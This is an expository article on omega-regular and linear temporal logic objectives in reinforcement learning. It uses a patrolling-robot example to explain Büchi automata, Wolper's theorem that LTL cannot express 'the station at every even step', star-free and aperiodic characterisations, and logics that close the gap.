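# Omega-regular and parity objectives in reinforcement learning

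## What are LTL goals and omega-regular goals?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase the total of a numerical reward it receives as it acts. An omega-regular objective replaces that reward with a requirement on an entire infinite run, such as "keep returning to the station forever, and never fall down the stairs". The name comes from automata theory, where omega (ω) marks infinite sequences and "regular" describes whatever a machine with finitely many states can check. Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a small formal language with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". LTL can express many omega-regular requirements, but not all. For example, the even-visit requirement says that a robot must visit a station at infinitely many even-numbered steps and at only finitely many odd-numbered ones. It is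 omega-regular, but no LTL formula expresses it.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) came to reinforcement learning from software. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that the classical definition of a correct program, one that stops with the right answer, does not fit operating systems, which normally keep running. An operating system should instead eventually respond to every request. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave the first solution for agents that learn to meet omega-regular goals without building a model of their environment.

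### The robot, its traces and its chance of success

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as having a finite set $S$ of states, a start state $s_0$, a finite set $A$ of actions, and a transition function $T$ that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of labels that are true there.

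As an example, suppose a robot moves among four places: home, a corridor, a station and a stairwell. At home it can wait, walk into the corridor, or try a shortcut. From the corridor it goes to the station, and from the station back home. The shortcut leads directly to the station with probability 0.95 and down the stairwell, which the robot cannot leave, with probability 0.05. Home is labelled *home*, the station *station* and the stairwell *trap*. The corridor has no label.

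A run is the infinite sequence of states and actions that the robot goes through, and its trace is the corresponding infinite sequence of label sets, with positions numbered from 0. A robot that always walks produces the trace {*home*}, ∅, {*station*}, {*home*}, ∅, {*station*} and so on, with the station at positions 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on. A goal is the set of traces that count as good.

A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It may use the entire history, and it may randomise. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and one that also never randomises is called positional. "Always take the short cut" is memoryless, but "take the short cut once, then walk from then on" is not. Meeting the even-visit requirement takes a little memory here. A robot that walks, and leaves home only at even-numbered steps, reaches the station at positions 2, 6, 10 and so on, so it succeeds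 with certainty. No memoryless policy has any chance of success in this building, because home is the same state whether the step number is even or odd.

Once the policy is fixed, the MDP's transition probabilities determine how likely each set of traces is. The policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its trace lies in the goal set. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents for many LTL tasks at once, expresses this probability as the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the run satisfies the goal and 0 if it does not. For the goal "station again and again, never the stairwell", always walking has a satisfaction probability of 1. Taking the short cut once and walking from then on gives 0.95. Always taking the short cut gives 0, because the chance of avoiding the stairwell on $n$ trips is $0.95^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows.

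### Why such a goal is not a reward per step

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward $r_i$ for each step $i$ and adds the rewards up in one of two ways. The discounted reward weights later steps less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the average reward looks at the long-run mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

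The obvious reward is 1 for each arrival at the station. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent earns about 3.3 by always walking and about 4.1 by always taking the short cut, so it learns the policy that is certain to end in the stairwell. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always walking is better, earning 33.3 against 13.8. One could add a penalty for falling, but how large it must be depends on the probability of a fall, which the learner does not know in advance.

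Ranking policies by average reward gives the right answer in this case (one third against zero) but the wrong answer in others. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that guarantees a good event every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of producing a good event at every step and otherwise produces none. If each event gives a reward of 1, the averages are 0.1 and 0.5. The average is therefore higher for the second policy, even though it is only half as likely to satisfy the objective.

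The mistake in both cases is rewarding frequency. "Again and again" only requires that the events keep happening, however slowly. A robot that reaches the station at around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has an average reward of zero but still fully meets the goal. *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency* (2024), for example, treats surveillance as visiting target states infinitely often, and notes that a policy with unlimited memory, optimized for efficiency, will visit them less and less often. If a visit is needed every hour, the goal has to include that time limit.

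Some goals also cannot be captured by maximizing average reward if the reward depends only on the present step, whatever values are chosen. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can idle or drive to the station and back. Every successful run idles forever after its one visit, so its average reward equals the reward for an idling step. A car that never sets off gets the same average. Maximizing average reward therefore cannot single out the successful policies, because the present step does not show whether the car has already visited the station.

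Another mismatch is that the goals describe infinite traces, while existing training methods, as Kazemi and colleagues observe, typically use discounted reward and keep resetting the environment to its initial state. No finite part of a run, however long, can show whether the robot visits the station infinitely often.

### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas start from labels. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, then so are $\neg\varphi$ (not), $\varphi\vee\psi$ (or), $X\varphi$ (next) and $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ (until). To say when a formula holds on a trace $w = w_0w_1w_2\ldots$, write $w^i$ for the rest of the trace from position $i$ on. Then:

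- a label $a$ holds on $w$ if $a$ belongs to $w_0$, the first label set;
- $\neg\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ does not, and $\varphi\vee\psi$ holds if at least one of the two does;
- $X\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds on $w^1$;
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds if there is some $i \ge 0$ such that $\psi$ holds on $w^i$ and $\varphi$ holds on $w^j$ for every $j$ before $i$.

"And" and "implies" come from "not" and "or" in the usual way. "Eventually" is $F\varphi = \mathit{true}\;U\,\varphi$, and "always" is $G\varphi = \neg F\neg\varphi$, that is, at no point does $\varphi$ fail. (Some older papers have a weaker $U$, which also holds if $\varphi$ goes on for ever and $\psi$ never arrives.)

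Three formulas cover most of what a patrolling robot needs.

$G\,\neg\mathit{trap}$ ("always not trap") means that the robot never enters the stairwell. A single fall violates the formula permanently, but no finite run can prove that it holds, because the robot could still fall later.

The formula $GF\,\mathit{station}$ means "always, eventually station". By definition, it holds when for every position $i$ there is a position $j \ge i$ with $\mathit{station} \in w_j$. No visit to the station is the last, so the robot visits it infinitely often.

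$FG\,\mathit{home}$ reads "eventually, always home". It holds if, from some position on, the robot stays at home for ever, whatever it did before. Swapping the two letters has changed the goal, and no trace of this robot satisfies both goals, since it is never at home and at the station in the same step.

Real tasks combine these pieces. In one experiment in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022), a robot in a 100-state environment must visit six places infinitely often, in any order, and always avoid a seventh. This goal is six $GF$ formulas and one $G\neg$ formula joined by "and". The requirement for Pnueli's operating system is $G(\mathit{request}\to F\,\mathit{grant})$. LTL can also express some counting. If $p$ is the label of the petrol station, "visit the petrol station exactly once" is $(\neg p)\;U\;(p \wedge XG\neg p)$, which means that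 $p$ is false until the first visit and false at every step after it.

### Automata that read endless traces

An automaton can also specify a set of traces. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, including one start state, and reads the trace one label set at a time. Each transition leads from a state to a next state on a given label set, and some transitions are accepting. The automaton accepts a trace if some run on that trace takes accepting transitions infinitely often. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi imagines a green light on the machine. The machine accepts a finite input if the light is on at the end. An infinite input has no end, so the machine accepts it if the light comes on infinitely many times.

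For $GF\,\mathit{station}$, the handbook chapter by Kupferman, in *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, has a two-state machine that fits. Call the states "dark" and "lit", and start in "dark". From either state, a label set that contains *station* leads to "lit", and any other label set leads to "dark". Every transition into "lit" is accepting. On the trace of the walking robot the light comes on at positions 2, 5, 8 and so on without end, so the machine accepts. If the robot stops visiting, the light goes out and stays out. (Kupferman and Vardi mark states as accepting instead of transitions. With marks on the transitions, one state is enough here: it has two loops, and the loop for *station* is the accepting one.)

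This machine is deterministic, meaning that each state and label set determine exactly one next state, so each trace has exactly one run. A nondeterministic automaton may offer several next states or none, and it accepts a trace if at least one possible run accepts. For example, an automaton for $FG\,\mathit{home}$ can begin in a state "roaming", where it can stay whatever it reads. When it reads a label set that contains *home*, it may instead move to a second state, "settled", which has the only accepting loop. It can stay there only while it keeps reading *home*. If the robot leaves, there is no next state and the run fails. If the robot stays home from some point on, a run that moves to "settled" after that point accepts. If the robot keeps leaving, every run that moves to "settled" eventually fails, and the run that stays in "roaming" never reaches the accepting loop, so the automaton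 rejects the trace.

No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces on which the robot eventually stays home forever. Kupferman's proof, slightly shortened, starts by supposing that such an automaton exists. It accepts the trace on which the robot is always home, so it takes an accepting transition after finitely many steps. If the robot then leaves home for one step and stays home forever afterwards, the trace is still good, so the automaton must take another accepting transition later. We can add another one-step departure after that transition, and repeat this process forever. Because the automaton is deterministic, its run on each new trace agrees with the previous run up to the new departure, so the runs combine into a single run on a single trace. That run takes infinitely many accepting transitions, so the automaton accepts a trace on which the robot leaves home infinitely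 often, which it should reject.

The distinction matters because an agent has to act without knowing the future, and, as Hahn and colleagues note, the right way to resolve a nondeterministic choice can depend on events that have not happened yet. Deterministic automata with a richer acceptance rule, such as the parity condition, avoid this problem and lose no expressive power.

### Omega-regular sets, and where LTL falls short

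A set of traces is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton, deterministic or not, accepts exactly the traces in it. Equivalently, it is a finite union of sets of the form $U V^\omega$, where $U$ and $V$ are regular sets of finite sequences. Ordinary regular expressions describe such sets by joining pieces, choosing between them, and repeating them any finite number of times, written $V^*$. $V^\omega$ instead repeats non-empty pieces from $V$ endlessly, so a trace in $U V^\omega$ has a finite beginning from $U$ followed by an endless sequence of pieces from $V$. In the table, a label stands for any label set that contains it, "any" stands for any label set, and $p$ is short for *station*.

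| Goal | LTL formula | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| never the stairwell | $G\,\neg\mathit{trap}$ | $(\neg\mathit{trap})^\omega$ |
| the station infinitely often | $GF\,p$ | $((\neg p)^*\,p)^\omega$ |
| home from some point on | $FG\,\mathit{home}$ | $\mathit{any}^*\,\mathit{home}^\omega$ |
| the station at every even step | none | $(p\;\mathit{any})^\omega$ |

Every LTL goal is omega-regular. Vardi states that for any LTL formula, one can construct a finite automaton on infinite words that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula holds. However, some omega-regular goals cannot be expressed in LTL, and the last row of the table is the standard example. This goal requires $p$ at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and allows anything at odd positions. An automaton for it needs only two states, "even" and "odd", which alternate at every step. It can leave "even" only if the label set contains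 $p$, but it can leave "odd" on any label set, and all its transitions are accepting. Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula holds on exactly these traces.

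## Why can LTL not require something at every second step?

"The station at every even step" looks easy enough to write in LTL, and there is an obvious formula to try:

$$p\;\wedge\;G(p\to X\neg p)\;\wedge\;G(\neg p\to Xp).$$

The first part requires a visit at position 0. The second rules out two visits in a row, and the third rules out two steps in a row without a visit. Together they force visits at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, but they also forbid visits at odd positions, which the requirement allows. A robot parked at the station forever produces the trace {*p*}, {*p*}, {*p*} and so on. This trace meets the requirement but violates the formula, because $p$ holds at both positions 0 and 1. Wolper rejects the formula because of this trace.

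A looser formula, $p\wedge G(p\to XXp)$, only requires that every visit be followed by another two steps later. The parked robot satisfies it. But a robot that visits at positions 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on meets the original requirement and violates the formula, because it visits at position 1 and not at position 3. The infinite conjunction $p\wedge XXp\wedge XXXXp\wedge\ldots$ would be correct, but LTL formulas are finite.

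The formula has to pick out the even positions using only the label $p$, which may also hold at odd positions.

### Wolper's theorem

Wolper proved that no LTL formula can express this requirement, first in a 1981 conference paper and then in the 1983 journal article. The result went against temporal logic's reputation at the time. Kamp had shown in 1968 that a temporal logic with "until" is as expressive as first-order logic over the ordered positions of a trace, and had therefore called such logics expressively complete. Wolper thought the term was a poor choice for computer science. In *Reasoning about Infinite Computation Paths* (1983), Wolper, Vardi and Sistla traced the claim of completeness to an assumption that reasoning about computations requires only first-order notions.

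Wolper's motivating case was a program that must check some condition every $n$ steps and may or may not check it in between. Vardi recalls in *From Löwenheim to PSL and SVA* that Intel considered LTL for a new specification language it started developing in 1997. The team concluded that LTL was not expressive enough, because Intel's existing language could already express many properties that LTL could not. In reinforcement learning, Kazemi and colleagues write that omega-regular languages "strictly generalize LTL", and Wolper's theorem justifies the word "strictly".

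The theorem concerns traces with a single gap. Let $t_i$ be the trace on which $p$ holds for $i$ steps, then fails for one step, then holds for ever:

$$t_i=\{p\}^i\;\emptyset\;\{p\}^\omega .$$

Positions start at 0, so the gap in $t_i$ is at position $i$. By Wolper's theorem, a formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on every $t_i$ with $i>n$.

The formula $XXp$ has two "next" operators and requires $p$ at position 2. It is false on $t_2$, where the gap is at position 2, and true on every $t_i$ with $i>2$. With $n$ operators, the formula $X\cdots Xp$ is false on $t_n$ and true on every $t_i$ with $i>n$, so the theorem's bound cannot be lowered.

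### The proof

The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. We assume that the theorem holds for the parts and show that it holds for the whole, using the fact that deleting the first step of $t_i$ leaves $t_{i-1}$.

The simplest formula is a single label. It has no "next" operators, so $n=0$ and the theorem concerns $t_1,t_2,t_3$ and so on. These all begin with a step where $p$ holds, so the formula $p$ is true on all of them. Any other label is false on all of them.

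If the formula is $\neg\varphi$ or $\varphi\vee\psi$, its parts contain no more "next" operators than the whole, so by assumption each part has one fixed truth value on all $t_i$ with $i>n$. These values determine the truth value of the whole, so it is fixed too.

If the formula is $X\varphi$, then $\varphi$ has $n-1$ "next" operators. $X\varphi$ is true on $t_i$ exactly when $\varphi$ is true on $t_{i-1}$. Because $i>n$, we have $i-1>n-1$, so $\varphi$ has its fixed value on $t_{i-1}$. Each "next" removes one step from the opening stretch, so a formula with $n$ of them removes at most $n$ steps.

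The remaining case, $\varphi\,U\,\psi$, is the interesting one, because "until" can reach arbitrarily far ahead and might seem able to find the gap and measure its distance. It can be unrolled by one step:

$$\varphi\,U\,\psi\quad\text{is equivalent to}\quad \psi\;\vee\;\big(\varphi\wedge X(\varphi\,U\,\psi)\big).$$

(The $X$ here is part of the explanation, not the formula, so it does not add to $n$.) By assumption, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ each have a fixed value on $t_{n+1},t_{n+2}$ and so on. If $\psi$ is true on these traces, then $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ is true on all of them. If $\psi$ and $\varphi$ are both false, it is false on all of them. If $\varphi$ is true and $\psi$ is false, then $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ is true on $t_i$ exactly when it is true on $t_{i-1}$, which is exactly when it is true on $t_{i-2}$, and so on down to $t_{n+1}$. All the later traces therefore have the same value as $t_{n+1}$,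 so on these traces the value of $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ can depend on what happens at the gap but not on the number of steps before it.

The proof needs no separate cases for "eventually" and "always", because both are abbreviations built from "until". Wolper's $U$ is the weaker "until" found in some older papers, but it unrolls in the same way, so the proof does not change.

In *An Effective Characterization of Properties Definable by LTL Formulae*, Kučera and Strejček (2004) prove a stronger version. They count only the nesting depth of "next" operators, so $Xp\wedge X\neg q$ counts as 1, not 2. The identical steps can be anywhere in the trace and have any label set. If the nesting depth is $n$, then $n+1$ identical steps in a row have the same effect on the formula's truth value as any larger finite number. Lamport had already observed the case $n=0$, where a formula without "next" has the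 same truth value whether a step occurs once or several times in succession.

### Every second step, every seventh step

Now suppose that some LTL formula expresses "the station at every even step" and has 100 "next" operators. In $t_{101}$, the only missing visit is at position 101, which is odd, so the trace meets the requirement. In $t_{102}$, the only missing visit is at position 102, which is even, so the trace violates it. Both numbers are greater than 100, so by the theorem the formula has the same truth value on both traces and gives the wrong result for one of them. A formula with more "next" operators fails in the same way on traces where the missing visit comes later.

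The argument works for every period $m\ge 2$. Given a formula with $n$ "next" operators that supposedly requires $p$ at positions $0,m,2m$ and so on, we can choose $k$ large enough that $km-1>n$. The trace $t_{km}$ has its gap at a multiple of $m$ and violates the requirement, while $t_{km-1}$ has its gap one step earlier and satisfies it. For an inspection every seventh step and a formula with 100 operators, we can use $k=15$, which gives the traces $t_{105}$ and $t_{104}$. (Wolper's printed proof swaps the two traces if positions start at 0, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The argument fails for $m=1$ because both traces violate the requirement. LTL can express that requirement, "the station at every step", as $Gp$.

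### The even-visit requirement

The even-visit requirement is a different goal from "the station at every even step", and neither implies the other. The robot may now skip any particular even step, but it may make only finitely many odd visits, so the parked robot fails. In symbols, a trace $w$ meets the even-visit requirement if

$$p\in w_i\ \text{for infinitely many even } i\quad\text{and}\quad p\in w_i\ \text{for only finitely many odd } i.$$

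The traces $t_i$ are no use here, because every one of them has infinitely many odd visits and so violates the requirement. A different family is needed. Let $e_k$ consist of $k$ blank steps, followed by a visit and a blank step repeated for ever:

$$e_k=\emptyset^k\,(\{p\}\,\emptyset)^\omega .$$

The visits in $e_k$ are at steps $k, k+2, k+4$ and so on. These steps are all even if $k$ is even and all odd if $k$ is odd, so the trace meets the requirement exactly when $k$ is even.

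Wolper's induction works almost unchanged for $e_1,e_2,e_3$ and so on, because these traces have the two properties it uses: they all begin with the same label set, and deleting the first step of one gives the next shorter one. At the first step, $p$ is now false on all of them instead of true, but the Boolean, "next" and "until" cases stay the same. A formula with $n$ "next" operators therefore has the same truth value on every $e_k$ with $k>n$. These traces include both even and odd $k$, so no LTL formula expresses the even-visit requirement.

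The same traces show that LTL cannot express either half of the requirement on its own. "Infinitely many visits at even steps" and "only finitely many visits at odd steps" are both true on $e_k$ when $k$ is even and both false when $k$ is odd.

No formula works even for the robot of the previous section, although its building produces only some of all possible traces and also has the label *home*. Suppose the robot waits at home for $k$ steps and then forever repeats a four-step round of home, corridor, station and home. It reaches the station at positions $k+2$, $k+6$, $k+10$ and so on. The trace now opens with the label set {*home*} at each step instead of blanks, and the induction works as before. A robot that waits 1,000 steps meets the requirement and one that waits 1,001 steps fails it, but every formula with fewer than 1,000 "next" operators has the same truth value for both.

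### The gap is not about infinite behaviour

The infinite length of runs is not why LTL cannot require "the station at every even step". LTL can express "infinitely often" as $GF\,p$, without the "next" operator, and any violation of the even-step requirement shows up after finitely many steps.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this idea precise. A set $P$ of traces is a safety property if every trace outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

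$$w\notin P\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{for some } i,\ \ w_0\ldots w_{i-1}\,v\notin P\ \text{ for every infinite } v.$$

If $p$ is missing at position 6, the first seven label sets are enough to show the violation. "The station at every even step" is therefore a safety property, like "never the stairwell", and a monitor with one bit of memory could detect a violation as soon as it occurs.

The even-visit requirement, by contrast, is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has some continuation that meets the requirement. Whatever the robot did in its first million steps, it can still succeed by visiting only at even steps from then on. LTL cannot express either requirement.

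LTL also cannot express some requirements that a single event can fulfil. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) gives the example of a label that eventually holds at an odd position. The same induction shows that LTL cannot express it, this time comparing traces with $k$ blank steps, one visit and then only blanks, for odd and even $k$.

Switching to finite traces does not help either. Kučera and Strejček (2005), in *The stuttering principle revisited*, prove general results of this kind for infinite traces and note that they all carry over to finite ones. A fixed deadline does help. If the requirement covers only the first 100 steps, the nested formula $p\wedge XX(p\wedge XX(p\wedge\ldots))$ expresses it, with 98 "next" operators to reach positions 2, 4 and so on up to 98. Wolper's theorem shows that this is the minimum. With 97 or fewer, a formula would have the same value on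 $t_{98}$, which misses a required visit, and on $t_{99}$, which does not. So the formula has to grow with the deadline, and without a deadline it would have to be infinitely long. The two-state automaton from the previous section expresses the requirement without a deadline.

### What a visible clock changes

Suppose that the trace carries a second label, *clock*, which holds at every even position and at no odd one. Then "the station at every even step" is easy to write:

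$$G(\mathit{clock}\to p).$$

The even-visit requirement becomes $GF(\mathit{clock}\wedge p)\wedge FG(p\to\mathit{clock})$. The first part requires infinitely many visits at even steps. The second requires every visit from some point on to be at an even step, so only finitely many visits are at odd steps.

This does not contradict the theorem. The proof relies on long stretches of identical steps, and a clock breaks them up. Where $t_{101}$ and $t_{102}$ began with {*p*} repeated, the label sets now alternate between {*p*, *clock*} and {*p*}, and deleting one step would break this alternation. The label sets at the gaps also differ, since the one at position 101 is empty and the one at position 102 is {*clock*}.

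The formula that failed at the start of this section works for the clock itself, since $\mathit{clock}\wedge G(\mathit{clock}\to X\neg\mathit{clock})\wedge G(\neg\mathit{clock}\to X\,\mathit{clock})$ is true exactly when *clock* holds at the even positions and nowhere else. An LTL formula can therefore check a clock that is already in the trace, but it cannot introduce a missing one. Wolper's article and Vardi's history both give formulas that introduce a clock by asserting that a suitable set of positions exists, but these formulas belong to more expressive logics.

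Whether LTL can express a goal thus depends on the labels as well as on the goal. For example, if a robot on a chequered floor must move to a neighbouring square at every step, the colour of its square alternates, so a label for the starting colour marks the even steps. The four-room building has no such label, and a designer cannot add one to the existing states, because "home" is the same state at even and odd steps. The designer would first have to split each state into two, one for even steps and one for odd, which makes eight states instead of four.

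The period of the clock matters too. A clock that ticks every four steps is enough for even positions, because at each of them the clock ticks either now or two steps later: $G((\mathit{clock}\vee XX\,\mathit{clock})\to p)$. A clock that ticks every two steps does not help express "the station at every third step". This follows from a more general theorem in Finkbeiner's lecture slides: for any LTL formula, once a block of steps repeats often enough, one more repetition does not change the formula's truth value. Suppose a run repeats the block {*p*, *clock*}, {*p*} $n$ times, misses the next visit, and then visits the station at every step. The missing visit is at position $2n$. If $n$ is a multiple of 3, so is $2n$, but $2(n+1)$ is not. A correct formula would therefore be false for $n$ blocks and true for $n+1$, however large such an $n$ is, which contradicts the theorem.

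Adding clocks of every period to LTL still leaves some properties inexpressible, because the clocks count steps, not visits. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) shows that a temporal logic on finite traces with such clocks expresses exactly the regular sets that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can recognise. A classical result of circuit theory is that these circuits cannot check whether the robot has made an even number of visits, so the logic cannot express that property.

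## Which goals lie outside LTL, and how can they be written?

LTL can express an omega-regular goal exactly when checking the goal requires no modular counting. The counting can concern steps, as in the even-visit requirement, but also visits or any other pattern that repeats. Logicians and algebraists reached this boundary from several directions, and Diekert and Gastin (2007), in *First-order definable languages*, collect the results in one theorem. For a set of traces, the following are equivalent:

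- some LTL formula defines it;
- some sentence of first-order logic defines it;
- some star-free expression describes it;
- it is aperiodic;
- some counter-free Büchi automaton accepts it.

### Positions and sets of positions

In first-order logic over a trace, variables stand for positions. The basic formulas are $p(x)$, which means that $p$ holds at position $x$, and $x<y$. Larger formulas combine these using "and", "or", "not", "for every position" and "for some position". For example, $GF\,p$ becomes $\forall x\,\exists y\,(x<y\wedge p(y))$.

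LTL is easy to translate into this logic one operator at a time, as Kumar (2010) does in *The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, because the definition of each LTL operator already refers only to positions and their order. Kamp proved that the opposite translation is also possible, though it is hard, for a temporal logic with both past and future operators. Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi later proved that the future operators are enough. Adding "previously" or "since" to LTL therefore doesn't help to express "the station at every even step".

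Monadic second-order logic can express that the station is visited at every even step because, unlike LTL, it can quantify over sets of positions. The station is visited at every even step if there is a set of positions that contains 0, contains exactly one of any two neighbouring positions, and contains only positions where $p$ holds. Only the set of even positions meets the first two conditions. Büchi proved in 1962 that this logic defines exactly the omega-regular sets.

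Two logics can define the same sets even though satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any trace meets a formula, is much harder for one than for the other. For LTL, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the formula's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Meyer showed that satisfiability for first-order logic is nonelementary, which means that no algorithm can solve it in time bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height.

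### Expressions without repetition

The expression $(p\;\mathit{any})^\omega$ for "the station at every even step" relies on endless repetition. A star-free expression may not use $^*$ or $^\omega$ to repeat a pattern, but it may use complement, "everything except". Wu (2005), in *Quasi-star-free Languages on Infinite Words*, builds these expressions from single label sets, the set of all finite sequences and the set of all traces, using union, complement and concatenation. Writing $\mathit{all}$ for either of the last two sets, "the station infinitely often" is

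$$\text{not}\,\big(\mathit{all}\cdot\text{not}\,(\mathit{all}\cdot p\cdot\mathit{all})\big).$$

The innermost part describes the traces with at least one visit, so its complement describes the traces with none. Adding any finite prefix to those gives the traces with finitely many visits, and the outer complement gives the traces with infinitely many.

The goal of a visit at every even step and no odd step, $(p\;\neg p)^\omega$, also has a star-free description, which says that the trace starts with a visit and no two neighbouring steps are alike. If visits at odd steps are optional, neighbouring steps can be alike, and no star-free expression describes the goal. McNaughton and Papert proved that star-free expressions have the same expressive power as first-order logic on finite traces, and Ladner and Thomas extended the result to infinite traces.

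### A test for whether LTL is enough

The algebraic description is the one that leads to a test. Call two finite sequences of label sets $u$ and $v$ interchangeable for a goal $L$ if replacing one by the other never changes whether a trace meets the goal. Wu requires this both for a single replacement and for a replacement inside a block that repeats forever. For all finite $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$xuyz^\omega\in L \iff xvyz^\omega\in L \qquad\text{and}\qquad x(yuz)^\omega\in L \iff x(yvz)^\omega\in L.$$

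Joining sequences end to end defines a multiplication on the classes of interchangeable sequences. With this multiplication, the classes form the goal's syntactic semigroup, which is finite if the goal is omega-regular. The goal is aperiodic if for every $u$ there is some $n$ such that $u^n$ and $u^{n+1}$ are interchangeable, meaning that after enough repetitions of any sequence, one more makes no difference. Schützenberger proved that the aperiodic sets of finite traces are exactly the star-free ones, and Perrin proved the same for infinite traces.

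Take the automaton for "the station at every even step", with its two states "even" and "odd". The test goes as follows.

1. Choose a sequence $u$ and see where it leads from each state. If $u$ is the single step {*p*}, it leads from "even" to "odd" and from "odd" to "even".
2. Repeat $u$. Two repetitions return each state to itself, and a third swaps them again, so the result never settles.
3. Look for a continuation that the automaton accepts from one of the two states and rejects from the other. One missed visit followed by visits forever, $\emptyset\{p\}^\omega$, will do. The automaton rejects it from "even", where a visit is compulsory, and accepts it from "odd".

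The traces $u^n\,\emptyset\{p\}^\omega$ are the $t_n$ from Wolper's theorem. They alternately violate and meet the goal as $n$ grows, so no two consecutive powers of $u$ are interchangeable, and the goal lies outside LTL. The even-visit requirement fails the test in the same way, because a blank step swaps the two states and the continuation $(\{p\}\,\emptyset)^\omega$ meets the requirement from "even" but not from "odd".

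The third step is essential, because an automaton can alternate between states even when the goal doesn't require it. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, and switch between them at every step whatever the label set, with every transition on a label set containing $p$ accepting. It accepts a trace exactly when the robot visits the station infinitely often, which is $GF\,p$. Both states accept the same continuations, so they can be merged into one. *Deciding FO-definability of Regular Languages* (Kurucz, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact criterion for finite traces. A goal over finite traces lies outside first-order logic if and only if its deterministic automaton has a reachable state $q$ and a sequence $u$ such that repeating $u$ leads from $q$ back to $q$, but a single $u$ leads to a state that accepts different continuations.

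For deterministic automata on finite traces, the smallest automaton is unique and can be used to check whether LTL can express a goal. With nondeterministic automata, checking the smallest one can give the wrong answer. Diekert and Gastin describe a nondeterministic automaton with three states that accepts sequences of length 0, 2, or 4 and more. It contains a two-step loop that a single step cannot replace, and no two-state automaton accepts the same set, yet LTL can express the set by excluding lengths 1 and 3.

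On infinite traces, comparing continuations can also lead to the opposite error, missing a real count. Another example, adapted from Diekert and Gastin, is the goal "from some point on, every stay at the station that ends has lasted an even number of steps". A finite beginning never matters for this goal, so a deterministic automaton for it accepts the same continuations from all its reachable states. Yet the trace $(\{p\}^n\,\emptyset)^\omega$, in which every stay lasts $n$ steps, meets the goal only if $n$ is even. The definition of "interchangeable" therefore includes replacement inside a block that repeats forever.

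An algorithm can carry out the full test for any Büchi automaton, but it can require a lot of computation. For each sequence and each pair of states, it determines whether the sequence can lead from the first state to the second and, if so, whether it can take an accepting transition on the way. Each pair therefore has three possibilities, which gives up to $3^{n^2}$ combinations for an automaton with $n$ states, or about 850 billion for five states. Diekert and Gastin avoid storing them all by building sequences one step at a time and storing only the current combination, which shows that the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, which follows from Cho and Huynh's proof of PSPACE-hardness for deterministic automata on finite traces.

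Even when LTL can express a goal, the formula may be long. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, translate any deterministic counter-free automaton into an LTL formula whose length is at most triply exponential in the size of the automaton. They report that no elementary bound was known before. Many automata have much shorter formulas, but given this bound, an automaton can be the more practical way to write such a goal.

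### Languages that close the gap

The most direct way to write "the station at every even step" is the omega-regular expression $(p;\mathit{true})^\omega$, where the semicolon means "followed by". Such expressions are easy to turn into automata, but they have no "and" or "not", so a designer who wants to add "never the stairwell" has to work it into the repeated pattern by hand. Allowing complement would solve this, but Wolper and colleagues point out that deciding whether an expression matches any sequence is then nonelementary, even for finite sequences.

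Wolper's own solution was to keep LTL and add new operators, each defined by a grammar. The grammar for even steps has two rules:

$$V_0\to v_1V_1,\qquad V_1\to v_2V_0.$$

Starting from $V_0$, the grammar generates only the infinite word $v_1v_2v_1v_2\ldots$. It thus defines a two-argument operator, $\mathcal{G}(\varphi,\psi)$, which requires $\varphi$ at every even step and $\psi$ at every odd one. The goal is $\mathcal{G}(p,\mathit{true})$. Satisfiability stays PSPACE-complete, as for plain LTL. Wolper and colleagues later replaced the grammars with automata and showed that the resulting logics define exactly the omega-regular sets, whether an automaton accepts by reaching a certain state once, by running forever, or by the Büchi condition. Leucker and Sánchez object in *Regular Linear Temporal Logic* that full expressive power requires infinitely many operators.

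Another option is to let a formula introduce its own clock. LTL with quantified labels can say "there is a way to place a label $q$ on the trace such that":

$$\exists q\;\big(q\wedge G(q\to X\neg q)\wedge G(\neg q\to Xq)\wedge G(q\to p)\big).$$

The first three parts are the formula that checks a clock, applied to $q$, and the last part requires a visit at every tick. Wolper calls this extension simple and elegant but rejects it because satisfiability is nonelementary in the worst case. That complexity comes from nesting quantifiers and negations. This formula has only a single "there is" at the front, so one can drop the quantifier and check the satisfiability of the LTL formula that remains.

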